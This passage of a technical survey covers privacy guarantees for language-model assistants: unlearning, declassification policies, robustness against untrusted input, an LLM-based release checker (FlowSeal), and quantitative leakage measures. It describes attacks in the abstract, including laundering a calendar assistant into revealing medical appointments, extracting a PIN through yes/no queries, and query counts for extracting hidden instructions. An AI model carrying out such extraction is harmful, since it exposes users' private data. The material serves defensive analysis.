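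Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, turn the comparison into a guessing game like those in cryptography. The observer chooses the training data and the records to forget, then receives an unlearned model and one retrained without those records, in random order, and must tell which is which. They tried four unlearning methods on a small image classifier. Their observer was right more than 60% of the time for every number of forgotten images they tested, and always right when the task was to forget a whole category. Some methods went too far, and the unlearned model showed fewer signs of training on the forgotten images than a model that had never been trained on them.

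An unlearning method without randomness provably cannot pass if training is random, because the observer can run the method on the original model and see which of the two candidates matches. Differentially private training can pass, but only with privacy parameters so small that the model learns almost nothing.

Even perfect retraining can reveal secrets, because an observer may have seen the model before the deletion. If a company publishes the total of its salaries before and after Alice deletes hers, the difference is Alice's salary. A deletion can also reveal other people's data. Suppose five people are aged 31, 40, 52, 60 and 75, and a website publishes their median age, 52. The 75-year-old then leaves, and the website publishes the median of the remaining four, using the lower of the two middle values. The new median reveals that somebody is 40.

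The median example is adapted from *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026), which also proves a much stronger result. The paper constructs a task that a program can carry out once with differential privacy. But if the program has to match retraining after each deletion, an attacker who controls a few dummy records can recover almost the entire remaining dataset. The number of remaining dummy records determines which questions about the real data the program must answer. The attacker deletes them one at a time and collects enough approximate answers to reconstruct the data.

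One response is to require that deletion leave no trace anywhere. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare the real world with an ideal one in which the user never sent the data. The combined contents of the company's memory and everything other people have seen must have nearly the same distribution in both. This protects the secret well, but it forbids the company from showing the data to anyone, even before the deletion request. Cohen and colleagues object that the definition rules out an ordinary bulletin board, where people post messages and later remove them.

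A weaker condition, deletion-as-control, concerns only what the company still holds after deletion. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) proves that hiding data from others does not guarantee this control, because a company can keep a copy forever without showing it to anyone.

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people who did not ask for deletion. A simulator receives the first published output and the deleted records, and must imitate all later outputs. The salary total passes because the simulator can subtract Alice's salary from the original total, but the median fails because nothing in the simulator's input reveals the 40. The definition deliberately leaves Alice's own salary unprotected, so it doesn't help someone who requests deletion in order to keep a secret.

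*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting and secrecy as separate requirements and imposes both. After a deletion, all later answers must have the same distribution as if the deleted data had never existed. The entire sequence of answers, before and after the deletion, must also satisfy differential privacy. The forgetting requirement adds no significant error beyond what privacy already requires for sums and similar statistics, but it can add a great deal when counting the distinct values in a dataset. These results concern simple statistics and do not provide a way to train a language model.

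### A secret in many documents

A secret that appears in several documents weakens all of these guarantees. Under pure differential privacy, changing k records multiplies ε by k. If ten documents contain the PIN and ε is 1 for each, the ceiling on the observer's probability rises from 0.00027 to 0.69. With 100 documents the ceiling is so close to 1 that the bound is useless. Vyas and colleagues' construction fails if copies of a work are in both halves of the dataset, because both models may then reproduce it and taking the minimum no longer suppresses it.

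Unlearning has the same problem. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, someone removes two circles from a dataset of shapes and retrains the model, which still recognises circles because it learned from the remaining ones. They suggest calling this "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for when the comparison is with a model that saw no circles. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a concept.

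The definition in *Hush!* accounts for repetition because it changes all the listed examples of a secret together. This requires more noise or fewer examples, and it does not protect a copy missing from the list. Ganesh and colleagues say that drawing up the list is perhaps the hardest part of using their definition. For code, they suggest tracking which files import a secret library and which programmers have worked on it.

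### What the comparison model may know

A comparison model can also infer the secret from documents left in its training data. Suppose a company's training data includes a memo stating the PIN and an email with the clue about Peterhouse's founding year. Leaving out only the memo gives a lenient comparison, and leaving out the email as well makes it stricter. Leaving out every mention of Peterhouse would make it stricter still, but the released model would then have to behave as if it had never been trained on text about the college.

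Comparing a model with one trained without a particular source can be too lenient when the secret could also be learned from another source. Cohen reports an objection from copyright law by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that people who copy a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, a patient whose diagnosis a model reveals will not be reassured that the model could have inferred it from a different file. The comparison is more appropriate when the developer's duty concerns a particular source, as when a contract requires deleting one dataset. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a model trained on mathematical reasoning that its developer had no right to use. The model may keep the resulting skill only if a model trained without that material would also have it.

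Developers can also choose a comparison model that learned from a separate, approved collection. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text and limits how far the released model may depart from it over a whole reply. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) explains why it can help to compare with several models. If at least one of them behaves safely on a given input, a model close to all of them should too. Using a separate collection avoids searching the main dataset for every copy of a secret, but the approved collection must not contain the secret either. Protected text can still get in indirectly, for example when a licensed parody repeats wording from an unlicensed original.

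Even a developer who has found every relevant document must decide what the comparison model is trained on instead of the secret. If the developer masks the PIN in the memo, the model still learns that the company has a safe with a PIN, which may be harmless. But a patient at a psychiatric clinic may want to hide the existence of a medical record as much as its contents, so the developer would have to leave the whole record out of the comparison model's training data.

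## Declassification: stating what may be revealed

An assistant that arranges meetings must base its replies on its owner's calendar. Noninterference forbids any such dependence, and a comparison model without the calendar cannot output the owner's free times. *Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, gives other examples of systems that must reveal something, such as a payroll database that publishes the average salary and a shop that releases information once the customer has paid. Computer scientists call this deliberate release declassification, and a declassification policy specifies which releases are allowed.

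### Permitting one function of the secret

The simplest policy names a function f of the secret and lets the observer learn its value. A system M complies if any two secrets with the same value of f lead to the same outputs with the same probabilities:

f(s) = f(s′) ⇒ Pr[M(s, q) ∈ O] = Pr[M(s′, q) ∈ O]

for every prompt q and every set of outputs O. If f has the same value for every secret, this is noninterference. If f(s) is s itself, the condition never compares two different secrets and allows anything.

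Suppose Anna's assistant may tell her colleagues whether she is free on Tuesday and nothing else. The secret s is her calendar, and f(s) is "free" if Tuesday is empty and "busy" if it is not. Here are four possible calendars:

| Calendar | Tuesday | Friday | f(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty | empty | free |
| B | empty | job interview | free |
| C | dentist | empty | busy |
| D | chemotherapy | empty | busy |

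The assistant must treat A and B alike, and C and D alike, but it may treat A and C differently. Suppose that under both C and D it says Anna is busy, but it adds "I'm sorry" to 10% of its replies under C and 40% under D. It has not mentioned an illness, but the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies is 0.3, so it violates the policy. The assistant must also answer questions about Friday the same way under A and B, so it cannot help anybody book a meeting on Friday.

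A compliant system has a simulator that needs only the prompt and the value of f. The simulator picks any calendar that gives f that value and runs the assistant on it. The formula limits what the assistant may release but doesn't require it to release anything, so an assistant that always says "busy" complies.

A policy can also permit several functions of the secret. The system then has to treat two secrets alike only if every permitted function gives the same value for both. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* applies this idea to programs. The programmer marks expressions in the code whose values may be released, and the program must reveal nothing beyond those values. An expression can include public information, which allows conditional policies such as "release the file if the payment exceeds the price".

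The formula doesn't account for how hard it is to work out the secret from f(s). If f scrambles each PIN into a different code, any two PINs have different values of f, so the policy also permits printing the PIN itself. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that policies permitting the release of encrypted or hashed data have this weakness. A policy for such data would need to limit observers to feasible computation, as semantic security does.

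Permitting a *kind* of question can also reveal more than the person who permits it expects. If colleagues may ask about any hour, they can eventually map all of Anna's free and busy time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, warn that such a pattern can reveal why someone is absent even after a program has removed words like "medical".

### What, who, where and when

The function f specifies *what* a system may release. Sabelfeld and Sands add three more dimensions.

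A policy can specify *who* may authorise a release. In one scheme, each piece of data has a label naming its owner, and only the owner can release it. Anna's assistant would then need an instruction from Anna herself before describing an appointment, even if a colleague claimed she had agreed.

A policy can specify *where* in the system a release may happen. For example, information might flow from the calendar to colleagues only through a small scheduling program. The language model that reads the whole calendar could then write only to Anna. Rushby's version of noninterference for the encryption device works this way, with the encryption unit as the only permitted route to the network.

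The last dimension is *when* information may be released. A company's assistant might be allowed to discuss quarterly results only after the company publishes them. Sabelfeld and Sands also include limits on how fast a secret can leak, such as Volpano and Smith's guarantee that a program cannot leak a secret in polynomial time. Some policies depend on earlier releases. A system that holds a ciphertext and its key might be allowed to release either one, but only if it has not already released the other.

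A policy that leaves out one of these dimensions can fail completely. Suppose a shop's assistant may reveal four digits of a 16-digit card number per purchase, but the policy does not say who chooses the digits. Someone who makes four purchases can ask for a different four each time and collect the whole number. In *Localized Delimited Release*, Askarov and Sabelfeld therefore argue for combining the dimensions, and give a condition that covers both what is released and where. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running language-model agents, goes further by tying each release to one sender, one recipient and one exact message, though it cannot control what the recipient does next.

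### Laundering

The card number is an example of laundering, in which someone uses a permitted release to extract a different secret. *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, gives two more examples. In one, a program that is allowed to publish the average salary first copies one employee's salary over everyone else's, so the published average is that employee's salary.

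In the second example, a program may reveal whether an electronic wallet contains enough money for a purchase. Suppose the wallet contains 13 coins. A malicious program spends 8, which leaves 5. It then spends 4, fails to spend 2, and spends 1. The successful purchases add up to 13, so the program has learned the exact balance.

Delimited release rejects both programs because it calculates the permitted values from the *original* secrets. Payrolls with the same average must produce the same output, and a program that publishes one person's salary violates this requirement.

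Anna's assistant is open to laundering if it can also edit her calendar. A colleague could write, "If Anna has a medical appointment on Friday, block out Tuesday", and then ask whether she is free on Tuesday. The reply is of a permitted kind and correctly describes the edited calendar, but it reveals something about Friday. Detecting this requires comparing two original calendars that both have Tuesday free, only one of which has a medical appointment on Friday. The colleague could extract a four-digit PIN from Anna's notes with fourteen yes-or-no answers obtained this way.

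### Four principles for definitions

Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for checking whether a definition of permitted release is sensible. They treat a definition's failure to meet one as a sign of possible weakness, but accept that some useful definitions will fail.

*Semantic consistency* means that replacing a part of the system that releases nothing with another part that behaves identically must not change the verdict on whether the system is secure. A developer would break this principle by approving Anna's assistant because its instructions forbid it to give reasons. If a copy without that instruction gives each reply with the same probability as the original, it reveals as much and deserves the same verdict. Whether two parts behave identically depends on the observer. If a secret is safe only because guessing it takes too long, a faster copy is not equivalent.

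*Conservativity* means that a policy permitting no release must amount to noninterference. Rollings and colleagues' measure is not conservative because it misses refusals whose wording depends on the secret. A definition can also be too strict. Sabelfeld and Sands examine one that rejects a program whose output would change only if a secret number were greater than itself, which is impossible. Rejecting every assistant with a calendar in its context would be a similar mistake, since the assistant might ignore it.

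The third principle, *monotonicity of release*, is that permitting more releases must never make a compliant system noncompliant. The formula satisfies this because each extra permitted function leaves fewer pairs of secrets to compare. Some definitions violate it by assuming that observers can see a release happen even when it reveals nothing, which is sometimes true of a real assistant. Suppose an assistant answers "busy" for any appointment on Tuesday, but shows the notice "shared with permission" only if the appointment is medical. Colleagues can then tell from the notice that the appointment is medical, which the answer was supposed to hide, so the developer has to count such notices among the outputs.

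*Non-occlusion* means that a permitted release must not hide another leak. A naive rule might require any two runs to look alike unless one of them includes a permitted release. This rule satisfies the other three principles, but it accepts any leak in a run that includes a permitted release. An evaluator would make the same mistake by setting aside every conversation in which the assistant properly said that Anna was busy, since in some of them it might have gone on to explain why. Delimited release also violates non-occlusion, because if a programmer marks an expression as permitted in code that never runs, it lets the rest of the program release the expression's value.

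### When untrusted text can influence a release

Anna's colleague got around the policy by influencing what the assistant did before it answered. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, studies a condition that rules this out. Under robust declassification, attackers may see what a system releases, but they cannot affect what it releases or whether it releases anything. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so an auditor needs to examine only what the system reveals when nobody interferes.

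Their definition is for programs without random choices. To adapt it to a language model, let a and a′ be any two texts that an attacker might supply, and let M(s, a) be the distribution of outputs when the secret is s. Robustness requires

M(s, a) = M(s′, a) ⇒ M(s, a′) = M(s′, a′)

for all secrets s and s′. If one text fails to distinguish two secrets, every other text must fail too.

Myers and colleagues enforce this with rules that a compiler can check. The program may release only data that the attacker cannot have altered, and only at a point in the code that the attacker cannot have caused it to reach. A language model that reads a stranger's message alongside the secret will normally break both rules, because the message can affect everything the model writes afterwards, including whether it releases anything.

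Even a well-behaved calendar assistant fails the strict condition. If a colleague writes "hello", the reply reveals nothing, whereas a question about Tuesday reveals whether Anna is free. Myers and colleagues had the same problem with a shop whose customers choose which information to buy. They solve it with endorsement, an explicit step after which the program treats an untrusted value as trusted. The relaxed condition, qualified robustness, assumes that an endorsed value could have been anything. In Anna's assistant, a short piece of trusted code could extract the day from the colleague's message, endorse only the day, and discard the rest.

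Endorsement also has dangers, which *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates with a sealed-bid auction. Alice's bid is hidden from Bob, but Bob can submit "Alice's bid plus 1" without knowing the amount. If the auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid and then opens both bids, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. The paper therefore allows a program to endorse a value only if the person who supplied it could have seen all the information that went into it. An assistant with Alice's sealed bid in its context could break this rule by drafting a bid for Bob. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proposes another rule for agents that prevents a program from endorsing the same data twice.

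Robustness does not limit how much a system releases. An assistant that emailed Anna's whole calendar to everyone each morning could still be robust, so a policy also needs a function f to specify what may be revealed.

### Who writes the policy?

A program can easily check whether Anna has anything scheduled on Tuesday. But she might want her assistant to read her diary and tell colleagues only whether she is well enough to travel. No exact function maps free text to that answer, and two careful readers might disagree about it.

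In Xu and colleagues' system, the application's developer writes the policy. For a scheduling task, the developer lists several possible messages, from a full explanation of someone's availability to a single suitable time. The software discards any that break the rules or do not give the recipient enough information to finish the task, then sends the one with the lowest estimated risk. A contract attached to the message specifies its purpose, recipient and lifetime, and whether other programs may forward or store it.

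Xu and colleagues tested this with groups of agents running on three small open models. They measured how much better an attacker could guess a secret by reading the agents' internal messages as well as their public output. When the agents shared information freely, the best of five attackers gained 32.6 percentage points. With the contracts, the gain was 3.5 points, and the agents also completed more tasks (57%, compared with 37% without them). On 400 harder cases that required private evidence, the contracts cut exposure of forbidden information from 58% of cases to 4%, but task success fell from 87% to 68%.

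Another test kept the released text the same and changed only the enforcement. Contracts reduced the share of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding a message or storing it permanently, that went through from 99.9% to 0.4%. However, the system can only choose the least revealing message on the developer's list, and the developer may not have thought of a better one.

Users could write the policy instead. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues, 2016) translates people's privacy expectations into logical rules that a computer can check. *PIMENTO* (2026) converts rules written in ordinary language into database queries that return only the permitted information. The system will enforce any mistake made in either translation as part of the policy.

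The model could also interpret the policy as it goes along. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case in which a model should disclose confidential information only to a user who gives the correct password. The models of the time struggled, and those that reasoned before answering were generally no better and often included the confidential information in their written reasoning.

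### Contextual integrity

Both projects that turn people's expectations into rules draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that whether it is acceptable to collect or pass on information depends on the norms of the setting. A norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about Anna's chemotherapy in confidence, but may not tell Anna's employer.

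Defining a separate function of the secret for each recipient can capture part of this. Anna's nurse might be allowed to learn about every medical appointment, while her colleagues could learn only whether she is free. But norms can also *require* a release, and *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) emphasises that society depends on both kinds of rule. An assistant that refused to tell an emergency doctor about the chemotherapy would violate a norm that requires release, but it would satisfy any policy of the form f(s) = f(s′).

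Norms can also leave cases undecided. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that a particular flow of information may have no norm to determine whether it is appropriate. But the formula gives an answer for every system once somebody has chosen f.

The formula also covers information that nobody has classified. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, discusses raw data such as bare GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning and so fall outside the norms entirely. Similarly, a colleague who hears "busy" every third Tuesday receives nothing labelled as medical information, but may guess that Anna is having treatment. If f covers only one Tuesday, the assistant may not reveal the pattern under the formula.

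*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses some of these norms in a formal logic, including norms that depend on past and future actions. Whether a run follows a rule such as "share the diagnosis only after the patient has agreed" depends on that run alone, so checking the rule would not detect the extra apologies for chemotherapy.

*PIMENTO* combines contextual integrity, which determines which information may flow, with differential privacy, which limits what recipients can infer about the rest. Ordinary differential privacy would add noise to hide even the information that the norms permit. *PIMENTO* adds less noise because it ignores changes to permitted information when calculating how much is needed. The result resembles the formula for f, but it allows a limited difference between the two distributions instead of requiring them to be exactly equal.

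### Letting a model decide what is safe

If nobody can write f as a program, a developer can ask a language model whether each message is safe to send. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built such a system, called FlowSeal, for personal assistants that handle email and shared documents. It gives protected records the highest of three security labels, the assistant's working memory the middle one and outside recipients the lowest. Anything the assistant writes after reading a protected record has at least the middle label. Ordinary code, which the assistant cannot switch off, intercepts every outgoing message c to a recipient d and lets it through only if

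label(c) ≤ label(d) or checker(c, d) = SAFE

The checker is a separate call to a language model. It receives the protected records and the proposed message, but not the conversation, and outputs either SAFE or BLOCKED. If the owner of a record agrees to share it with someone, the system changes that person's label.

Shim and colleagues prove that text derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof shows that the assistant cannot avoid the checker, but it does not show that the checker is right. FlowSeal relies on a particular language model's judgement of whatever text it is given, whereas Goldwasser and Micali's cipher relies on a well-studied mathematical problem.

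In their tests the judgement was usually good. FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of the protected items under any of eight attacks, and the assistant still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best system that relied on instructions alone. These results depended on the checker. Under one attack, replacing it with a rule that always answers SAFE raised the leakage from 0.5% to 24.9%, and a rule that always answers BLOCKED reduced success on harmless tasks to zero. The checker mainly erred by missing paraphrased secrets and blocking harmless messages that mentioned a record by name. FlowSeal also released fewer of the items that the owner would have agreed to share if asked. It delivered 32.7% of them, compared with 61% to 86% for four other systems, mostly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

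A more accurate model would make fewer of these errors, but any checker that reads only the records and one message would still miss some leaks. Suppose the assistant picks a number at random from all 10,000 possibilities, which satisfies noninterference. If it picks 4821, the checker blocks the message because it matches the PIN, and the assistant picks again. The stranger can now receive any number except the PIN, so the checker has created the same leak that the original PIN assistant had. The checker would also approve a harmless-looking refusal even if its wording depended on the PIN.

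Hiding the conversation from the checker makes the checker harder to manipulate, but declassification is still not robust. The assistant writes the proposed message after reading the stranger's text, so the stranger can influence what the checker reads and what the system releases.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lets a model propose a release but leaves the final decision to ordinary trusted code, which checks the proposal and issues a value of a narrow type, such as a time interval or an item from a fixed list. For Anna's assistant, the code could look up Tuesday in her calendar and send one of two fixed sentences. If the model cannot edit the calendar and has no other way to reach her colleagues, a programmer can confirm from the code that the content of each reply depends only on f. The method does not work for long explanations in ordinary language, so it would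 not help an assistant that has to summarise Anna's medical notes for an insurer.

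## Measuring leakage in bits and in guesses

Noninterference and declassification policies both treat every forbidden leak alike, however small. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much an observer learns from an output, so a developer can tolerate small leaks and rule out large ones. Researchers have proposed many such measures, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

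### Average uncertainty and a single guess

The oldest measure, mutual information, comes from Shannon's theory of communication. It answers the question of how far the output reduces the observer's uncertainty on average:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

H(S) is the entropy of the secret before the observer sees the output O, and H(S | O) is the entropy that remains afterward, averaged over the possible outputs.

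Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, observed that most researchers had settled on mutual information as the measure of leakage, and used two programs to show how it can mislead. Suppose the secret is a random 64-bit number. Program A prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.17 bits for A and 9 bits for B, so B seems to leak slightly more. But an observer of program A can guess the secret correctly at least one time in eight, while an observer of program B has one chance in 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion. The measure can mislead because entropy is an average, which can remain high even when the secret is easy to guess.

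Smith therefore proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. Before seeing any output, an observer with one guess does best by naming the likeliest secret, and is right with probability

V(S) = max over s of P(S = s)

After seeing the output, the observer names whichever secret is now likeliest. The average chance of being right is

V(S | O) = Σ over o of max over s of P(S = s) × P(O = o | S = s)

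Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(S | O) / V(S)]. One bit of leakage means the output doubles the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try. If the secret is uniformly random and the program makes no random choices, the leakage is log₂ of the number of different outputs the program can produce. Program A has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and leaks about 61 bits, while program B has 2⁹ and leaks 9 bits.

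Smith also describes a third program, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret, so it leaks 61 bits too. Program A reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time, and the observer knows when it has, while the third program always leaves eight candidates. The third program is worse if the observer can try all eight, but program A may be worse if a wrong guess sets off an alarm.

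### Two assistants that leak one bit

The same problem arises with PINs. Suppose two assistants each hold a uniformly random four-digit PIN. The list assistant prints 5,000 distinct four-digit numbers, never including its PIN. The rare-leak assistant refuses to discuss its PIN but prints it in one randomly chosen conversation out of every 10,000.

The list leaves 5,000 equally likely candidates. Entropy falls by 1 bit, from log₂ 10,000 to log₂ 5,000. The chance of guessing the PIN in one try doubles from 1/10,000 to 1/5,000, so the min-entropy leakage is also 1 bit.

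The rare-leak assistant reveals all 13.3 bits of its PIN with probability 1/10,000 and nothing otherwise. Its mutual information is therefore 13.3/10,000, or about 0.0013 bits. But the stranger's chance of naming the PIN after one conversation is

1/10,000 × 1 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 2/10,000

That is almost exactly double the original chance, so the min-entropy leakage is about 1 bit. The list assistant leaks about 750 times as much as the other when measured by mutual information, but a thief with a single guess would do equally well with either.

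### What the observer stands to gain

A thief may have more than one guess, or may need only part of the secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage to cover such cases. A gain function g(w, s) states how much the observer gains by taking action w when the secret is s. The action might be naming one PIN, naming 100 PINs or guessing whether the PIN is odd. Before and after the output, the observer's best average gains are

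V_g(S) = max over w of Σ over s of P(S = s) × g(w, s)

V_g(S | O) = Σ over o of max over w of Σ over s of P(S = s) × P(O = o | S = s) × g(w, s)

The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(S | O) / V_g(S)]. If the gain is 1 for naming the exact secret and 0 otherwise, this is min-entropy leakage.

With 100 guesses, a thief starts with a 1% chance of getting the PIN. The list raises that chance to 2%, a leakage of 1 bit. One conversation with the rare-leak assistant raises it only to about 1.01%, a leakage of 0.014 bits, because the small chance of a leak adds little to the chance the thief already has from guessing.

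The ratio is sometimes the wrong comparison. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program prints one user's password. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of guessing one user's password, where the guesser chooses the user, rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1, which is serious for that user. By ratio, both are leaks of 10 bits. The *difference* between the chances before and after the leak distinguishes the two cases, because it is negligible in the first and about 0.999 in the second.

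Differences also suit harms that can be measured in money. Suppose a thief gains $100 by entering the correct PIN, loses $1 by entering a wrong one, and can choose not to guess. The list assistant is worth nothing to this thief, because a 1-in-5,000 chance of $100 doesn't justify risking $1. The rare-leak assistant is worth one cent per conversation, because the thief can guess only when it prints the PIN. Goldwasser and Micali's advantage is also a difference. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, nevertheless prefer the ratio for secrets such as passwords. The initial chance of guessing a password is so small that even a large relative improvement makes a tiny difference.

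### The worst case

A developer may know neither the observer's beliefs nor what they want to learn. Worst-case capacity answers the question of how much the output could help *anyone*:

C = log₂ [Σ over o of max over s of P(O = o | S = s)]

C is the sum, over all outputs, of the highest probability that any secret gives each output. The formula contains no prior and no gain function. No prior and gain function (with gains between 0 and 1) can produce a g-leakage above C, a result Alvim and colleagues call the "Miracle Theorem".

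Issa and colleagues arrive at the same formula by letting the observer guess any feature connected with the secret, even one that the secret only partly determines. Their example is an eavesdropper who times the gaps between someone's keystrokes to guess a password. The same timings could fit several passwords, but they make some likelier than others. If the capacity is 1 bit, the timings can at most double the chance of guessing the password or anything else connected with the timings.

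Both PIN assistants have a capacity of about 1 bit. In the two-candidate game, the list of 5,000 numbers raised the stranger's success rate from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, which is within the factor of 2 that 1 bit allows. Issa and colleagues also prove that a capacity of c bits can raise the chance of a correct guess by at most 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, which is 50 percentage points here.

Capacity is never smaller than mutual information, but it still averages over outputs, and so it hides the rare-leak assistant's one terrible reply. Saeidian and Cervia (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure each output separately. The leakage of an output o is

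log₂ [max over s of P(O = o | S = s) / P(O = o)]

Every list the first assistant can print leaks 1 bit. The second assistant's refusals leak nothing, but the reply containing the PIN leaks 13.3 bits. *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) studies systems that keep the leakage from every output within a chosen limit. Of these two assistants, only the first meets a limit of 1 bit.

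| Measure | Question | List assistant | Rare-leak assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much does average uncertainty fall? | 1 bit | 0.0013 bits |
| Min-entropy leakage | How much better is one guess? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| g-leakage, 100 guesses | How much better are 100 guesses? | 1 bit | 0.014 bits |
| Worst-case capacity | How much could it help anyone? | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Largest leakage of one output | How bad is the worst reply? | 1 bit | 13.3 bits |

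The right measure depends on the harm. Min-entropy leakage suits a cash machine that keeps the card after one wrong PIN, and g-leakage suits a lock that allows 100 attempts. For a bank whose assistants each hold a different customer's PIN, the worst reply matters most. In a million conversations, rare-leak assistants would fully reveal about 100 customers' PINs, while list assistants would not fully reveal any.

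A limit on how much the worst reply may leak can also be too strict. A password checker that answers "yes" to a correct guess leaks the whole password, even though someone who doesn't know the password will almost never get that reply. Smith rejected an earlier worst-case measure under which a password checker was as bad as a program that prints the password.

### How leakage adds up

The capacity of a whole conversation is at most the sum of the capacities of its replies if the replies are independent of one another once the secret is fixed. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) derive this from a more general theorem about g-leakage in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*.

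The original PIN assistant, which picks each number independently, leaks log₂ (10,000/9,999) bits per reply, or about 0.000144. For 5,000 replies the bound is 0.72 bits, which is almost exactly the true leakage. For 100,000 replies it is 14.4 bits, which is more than the PIN contains. By then the stranger can guess the PIN correctly about 80% of the time, which is a leakage of about 13 bits.

The list assistant shows why independence matters. Each number on its list also leaks 0.000144 bits by itself, and 5,000 of these add up to 0.72. But the whole list leaks 1 bit, because the assistant never repeats a number, so each one eliminates a new candidate. In an extreme case from Kawamoto and colleagues, two bits that leak nothing separately reveal the whole secret together, like the key and the ciphertext in Shannon's cipher.

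When replies are independent, their combined capacity is at most the sum of their individual capacities, but their combined min-entropy leakage for a particular prior can exceed the sum of their individual leakages. Kawamoto and colleagues consider a yes-or-no secret that is "yes" with probability 0.9, and hints that are each correct 90% of the time. After one hint, the observer can do no better than always answer "yes", so the success rate stays at 90% and the leakage is zero. After two hints, the observer should answer "no" if both hints are "no", which raises the success rate to 97.2% and the leakage to 0.11 bits.

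The number of bits one reply leaks can also be a poor guide to how much the next will leak. A password checker and a program that reports whether a guess is too high each give one of two answers, and by min-entropy each leaks 1 bit about a random four-digit PIN. Ten attempts with the password checker distinguish only 11 cases, so the stranger has 11 chances in 10,000 of knowing the PIN or guessing it next. Ten well-chosen comparisons distinguish 1,024 cases, so the chance is about 10%. Smith raised this contrast as a problem for min-entropy leakage. Mutual information reflects the difference better, assigning about 0.0015 bits to the first password check and 1 bit to the first comparison.

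The two measures differ because they were designed for different situations. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that mutual information comes from Shannon's theory of channels that are used many times, while min-entropy leakage suits an observer who sees only one or a few outputs.

### How many queries an observer needs

If each reply carries only a little information, an observer needs many replies to identify a long secret. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a lower bound for attacks on language models. Their main formula states that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least

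log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the mutual information per query. This can't be right in general. If the model reveals the secret in its first reply, one query is enough for any ε, but the formula grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

The paper also gives a bound based on Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects remaining entropy with the chance of error. This version is sound. If the secret has K equally likely values, the number of queries N satisfies

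N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I

When the observer chooses each prompt after reading earlier replies, I has to be the most mutual information that any single reply could carry, whatever the observer believes by then. The leakage under the original prior isn't enough, because a prompt that reveals almost nothing at the start can reveal a lot once the observer has narrowed down the candidates.

For a four-digit PIN and a failure rate of 10%, the numerator is about 11 bits, so an observer needs at least 11 yes-or-no answers, and in practice 14. For the original PIN assistant, the bound is about 76,000 replies, and an exact calculation gives about 107,000.

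The bound limits how reliably an observer can succeed, but it doesn't rule out early success by luck. Under the bound, an observer needs more than 8,000 conversations with the rare-leak assistant to have a 90% chance of getting the PIN, yet one stranger in 10,000 gets it in the first conversation.

Kaneko and Baldwin compared their theory with attacks on seven models from 2024 and 2025, whose aims included extracting hidden instructions and recovering deleted text. The number of queries needed depended greatly on what the attacker could see:

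| What the attacker sees | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|
| Answer text only | about 1,000 |
| Answer text and token probabilities | about 100 |
| Answer text and the model's written reasoning | a few dozen |

Doubling the estimated leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed by attacks that adapted to earlier replies. Attacks with a fixed set of prompts did not follow this pattern. Making the models' word choices less random reduced the leakage and made the attacks slower.

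These results support the idea that attackers need fewer queries when they can see more of the computation, but they don't establish a safe number of queries. The experiments measured leakage about whether an attack had succeeded, which is at most one bit, rather than about the content of the secret. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated mutual information with methods that can only underestimate it on average. A developer who puts an underestimate into the formula will conclude that attackers need more queries than they do.

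### Information censorship

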